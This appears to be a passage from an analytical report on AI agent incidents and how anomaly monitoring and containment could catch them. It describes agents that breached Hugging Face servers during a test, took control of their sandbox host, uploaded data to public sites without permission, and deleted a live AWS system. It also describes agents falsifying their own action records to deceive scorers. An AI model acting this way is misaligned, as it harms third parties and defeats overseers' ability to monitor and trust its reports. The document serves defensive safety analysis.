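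The attack on Hugging Face is probably the best real example of anomaly detection catching agents doing something new. But the baseline was the normal behaviour of Hugging Face's servers, not of OpenAI's agents. Normal behaviour is easier to define for those servers, because a stranger should never be running commands on them. The attackers still had about two days. The attack began on a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response.

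OpenAI linked its agents to the breach nine days after the breach began and four days after Hugging Face announced it. The company says that its current monitor, which reads the agents' reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly. However, the claim concerns a kind of failure that OpenAI now understands with hindsight. OpenAI's coding monitor tended to underrate serious misbehaviour that its instructions didn't describe.

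The new rules for responding to alerts may be more important. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can prove within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, staff in June would have had to show that the agents' behaviour was harmless, instead of deciding whether it was bad enough to stop the test. The rule will cause many needless pauses if most alerts are false, and the surveyed security teams often need hours to resolve one.

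Most of this chronology is OpenAI's own account. METR's investigators looked mainly at 7 to 13 July, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded assessing how effective its safeguards and response were.

### Agents that altered their own records

METR also found evidence against relying on an agent's own trajectory. Some agents developed a way to make the record show one action while the computer carried out another, in order to hide from the scorer how they had obtained an answer. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, contained actions falsified in this way. The examples METR found were small tests, but its investigators acknowledge that they could have missed more careful ones. They relied heavily on language models to read the transcripts because three people could not read that much text in six days.

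OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's account, in which the log stored a false result exactly as it was produced, unless OpenAI means that no agent edited a log after it was stored.

An encoding of such a trajectory would contain the false action, and the run could receive a low deviation score because the agent chose an ordinary action to display. The preparations for the deception remained visible, so a monitor could look for those. Recording system calls and network traffic from outside the agent, as Bühler and colleagues do, would give the developer a second record to compare with the first. But the recorder must be kept where the agent cannot access it, because some of OpenAI's agents took control of the machine running their isolated environment.

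### Containing the simulation

The breach began during a test, before the main model was released. A simulation is supposed to make mistakes harmless, but this one failed because a shared server connected its environment to real systems. Smaller leaks can happen in ordinary simulations. For example, one agent in the joint test by Singapore and South Korea added flights to a real calendar.

OpenAI now blocks both direct and indirect internet access for its riskiest tests. It runs the agents' code in virtual machines behind two independent network barriers. An agent can try many times to find a gap, so a single barrier that usually holds isn't enough. OpenAI is also building tools to stop every test of a given type at once, and plans to use its own models to search for weaknesses in these defences.

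Isolating an agent can provoke misbehaviour if it makes a task impossible. On 8 May, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on online files, but the agent had no internet access. After a long search for a solution, it tried to get through the package server. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings particularly often when they lacked the tools or internet access they expected, and that training sometimes rewarded them for it. A developer who cuts off internet access should provide local copies of whatever the tasks require. It would also make sense to let agents report that a task is impossible without giving them a worse score for it. The records can help identify such tasks. No earlier attempt had solved 198 of the tasks, which made those worth checking.

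The agents must also be isolated from each other. On 19 July, a different model found material that earlier agents had left on the server and used it to regain control. Resetting each agent's environment doesn't help if a shared service keeps the files. Sharing also undermines the rule of three, which assumes independent runs, because a thousand agents that read the same message board are closer to one large run.

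Tests without safeguards need the strongest containment, but they are the least representative of the released product. In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI ran the same kind of test with the instructions and software from its coding product, and found that this setup could reduce the model's tendency to attack systems outside the task by a factor of more than 100. A baseline from the original test would therefore have greatly overestimated the danger from the product. Anyone using the product's baseline to plan the test would have greatly underestimated the danger.

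### Uploads and a deletion

Most incidents are smaller. Bühler and colleagues describe two that OpenAI disclosed in a series of reports that began in September 2026. In one, an agent already had the correct data on its own machine, but its browser tool could cite only something with a web address, so it uploaded the data to a public text-sharing site without permission. In the other, several agents building a spreadsheet together had instructions to use only local files. A fault prevented them from reading each other's files, so they passed the spreadsheet through a public file-sharing site.

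Bühler and colleagues don't report what OpenAI had simulated beforehand, who noticed the uploads or how long that took. The destination is most likely what looked unusual, though this is again an inference. An agent that does research visits new websites all the time, so an alarm for every unfamiliar site would be useless. An alarm for sending data to an unfamiliar site would go off much less often, but it would need a record of uploads made inside scripts. For the agents with the spreadsheet, a rule against all outside connections would have been enough, because their instructions already prohibited such connections.

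Bollinger and colleagues cite a more damaging incident from December 2025. A coding agent at Amazon Web Services, given the routine task of fixing a bug, chose to delete the live system and rebuild it as the most efficient solution, which caused a 13-hour outage. Deleting an entire system would almost certainly be unusual for a bug fix, but an alarm raised a minute later would have been too late, so the incident supports requiring approval before the agent acts. It also shows why a simulation should include an action's effects as well as whether it succeeds. In a test environment with no users, deleting and rebuilding everything might look like an efficient repair.

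In the breach and both uploads, the agent lacked something it needed to finish the task as intended: a solvable problem, a web address or access to a colleague's file. A developer can recreate this kind of obstacle in a well-contained simulation by removing a file or disabling a tool, then run the task many times and have people read what the agents do instead. The developer doesn't need to predict a particular response, such as using a public file-sharing site.
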